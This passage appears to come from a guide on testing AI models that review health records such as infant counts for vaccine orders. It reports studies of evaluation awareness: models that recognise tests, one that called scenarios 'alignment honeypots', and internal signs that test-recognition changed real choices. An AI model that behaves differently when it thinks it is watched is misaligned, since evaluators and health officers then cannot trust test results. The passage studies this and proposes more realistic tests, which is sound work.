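A model that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be with a real officer. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the same tasks worded in two ways. Prompts that sounded like a test made its reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, with little or no consistent gain in accuracy. Praising caution in the prompt reduced confident wrong answers but increased hedging, while praising competence made replies shorter and riskier. Test-like headings in Urdu had similar effects to the English ones, and sometimes lowered accuracy when the model reasoned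 at length.

A paired test partly corrects for general caution, because caution raises the flagging rates for both faulty and sound files. If the selective model became more careful and flagged 75 percent of faulty files and 30 percent of sound ones, its score would be 0.45, close to the original 0.5. But a ministry that relied on those rates would expect three times as many false alarms and fewer missed faults than it would get in daily use. The correction also fails if only the faulty file looks artificial, because the model would then be more careful only with the files it should flag.

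Newer models recognise tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports figures from Anthropic's system card. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations and found signs in 43 percent of those with Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32 percent. cheema objects that the card contains almost nothing about how these choices changed or by how much. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the effects on behaviour as modest so far.

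Mentioning an evaluation in the prompt may also have little effect on how often some models hedge. *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?*, an informal test on a personal blog, found that Claude Opus 4.7 used 0.39 to 0.40 hedging phrases per reply with or without the mention. The model may still have hedged different things in each case.

Many of the examples that worry researchers come from tests with an obvious temptation to misbehave. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Meta's Muse Spark named two testing organisations in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". A request for a vaccine order is much less conspicuous, but a model could still recognise it as a test from perfectly clean formatting, invented place names or a district with exactly 10,000 infants.

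The tester can reduce the problem by starting from real requests, with the users' permission, and planting the fault in a copy. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues recommend neutral wording, or running each task in both wordings to see whether the results differ. If the model flags 30 percent of sound tables in the test but only 10 percent of similar tables in ordinary use, the test doesn't measure how the model will behave for officers.

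The best protection against artificial-looking files is to use real cases, such as the Kinshasa infant counts. A tester could give the model a health zone's old infant total, ask for an order, and compare the order with what the count showed. Each case has to be more recent than the model's training data and should stay unpublished until the test is over, or the model may remember the count. The set should also include zones where the old total turned out to be right.
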